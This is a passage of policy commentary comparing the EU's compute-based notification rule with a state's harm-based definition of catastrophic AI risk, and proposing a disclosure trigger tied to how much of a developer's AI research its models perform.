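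The strongest argument for a test based on capability or computing power is that it allows action before harm occurs. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training begins. The state definition also covers harm that hasn't happened yet, but only if a developer can foresee it. That works reasonably well for pathogens, which people have studied for decades, but badly for automated AI research.

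A state could keep its definition of catastrophic risk and add a capability as a separate trigger for disclosure. For example, a developer would have to tell regulators when its models did more than, say, half of its AI research, without first assessing whether anyone might die as a result. The 50% threshold would be arbitrary, and companies would argue about how to measure it. But a company wrongly judged to have crossed it would only have to file a report, so lawmakers wouldn't need to settle what AGI is before requiring disclosure.
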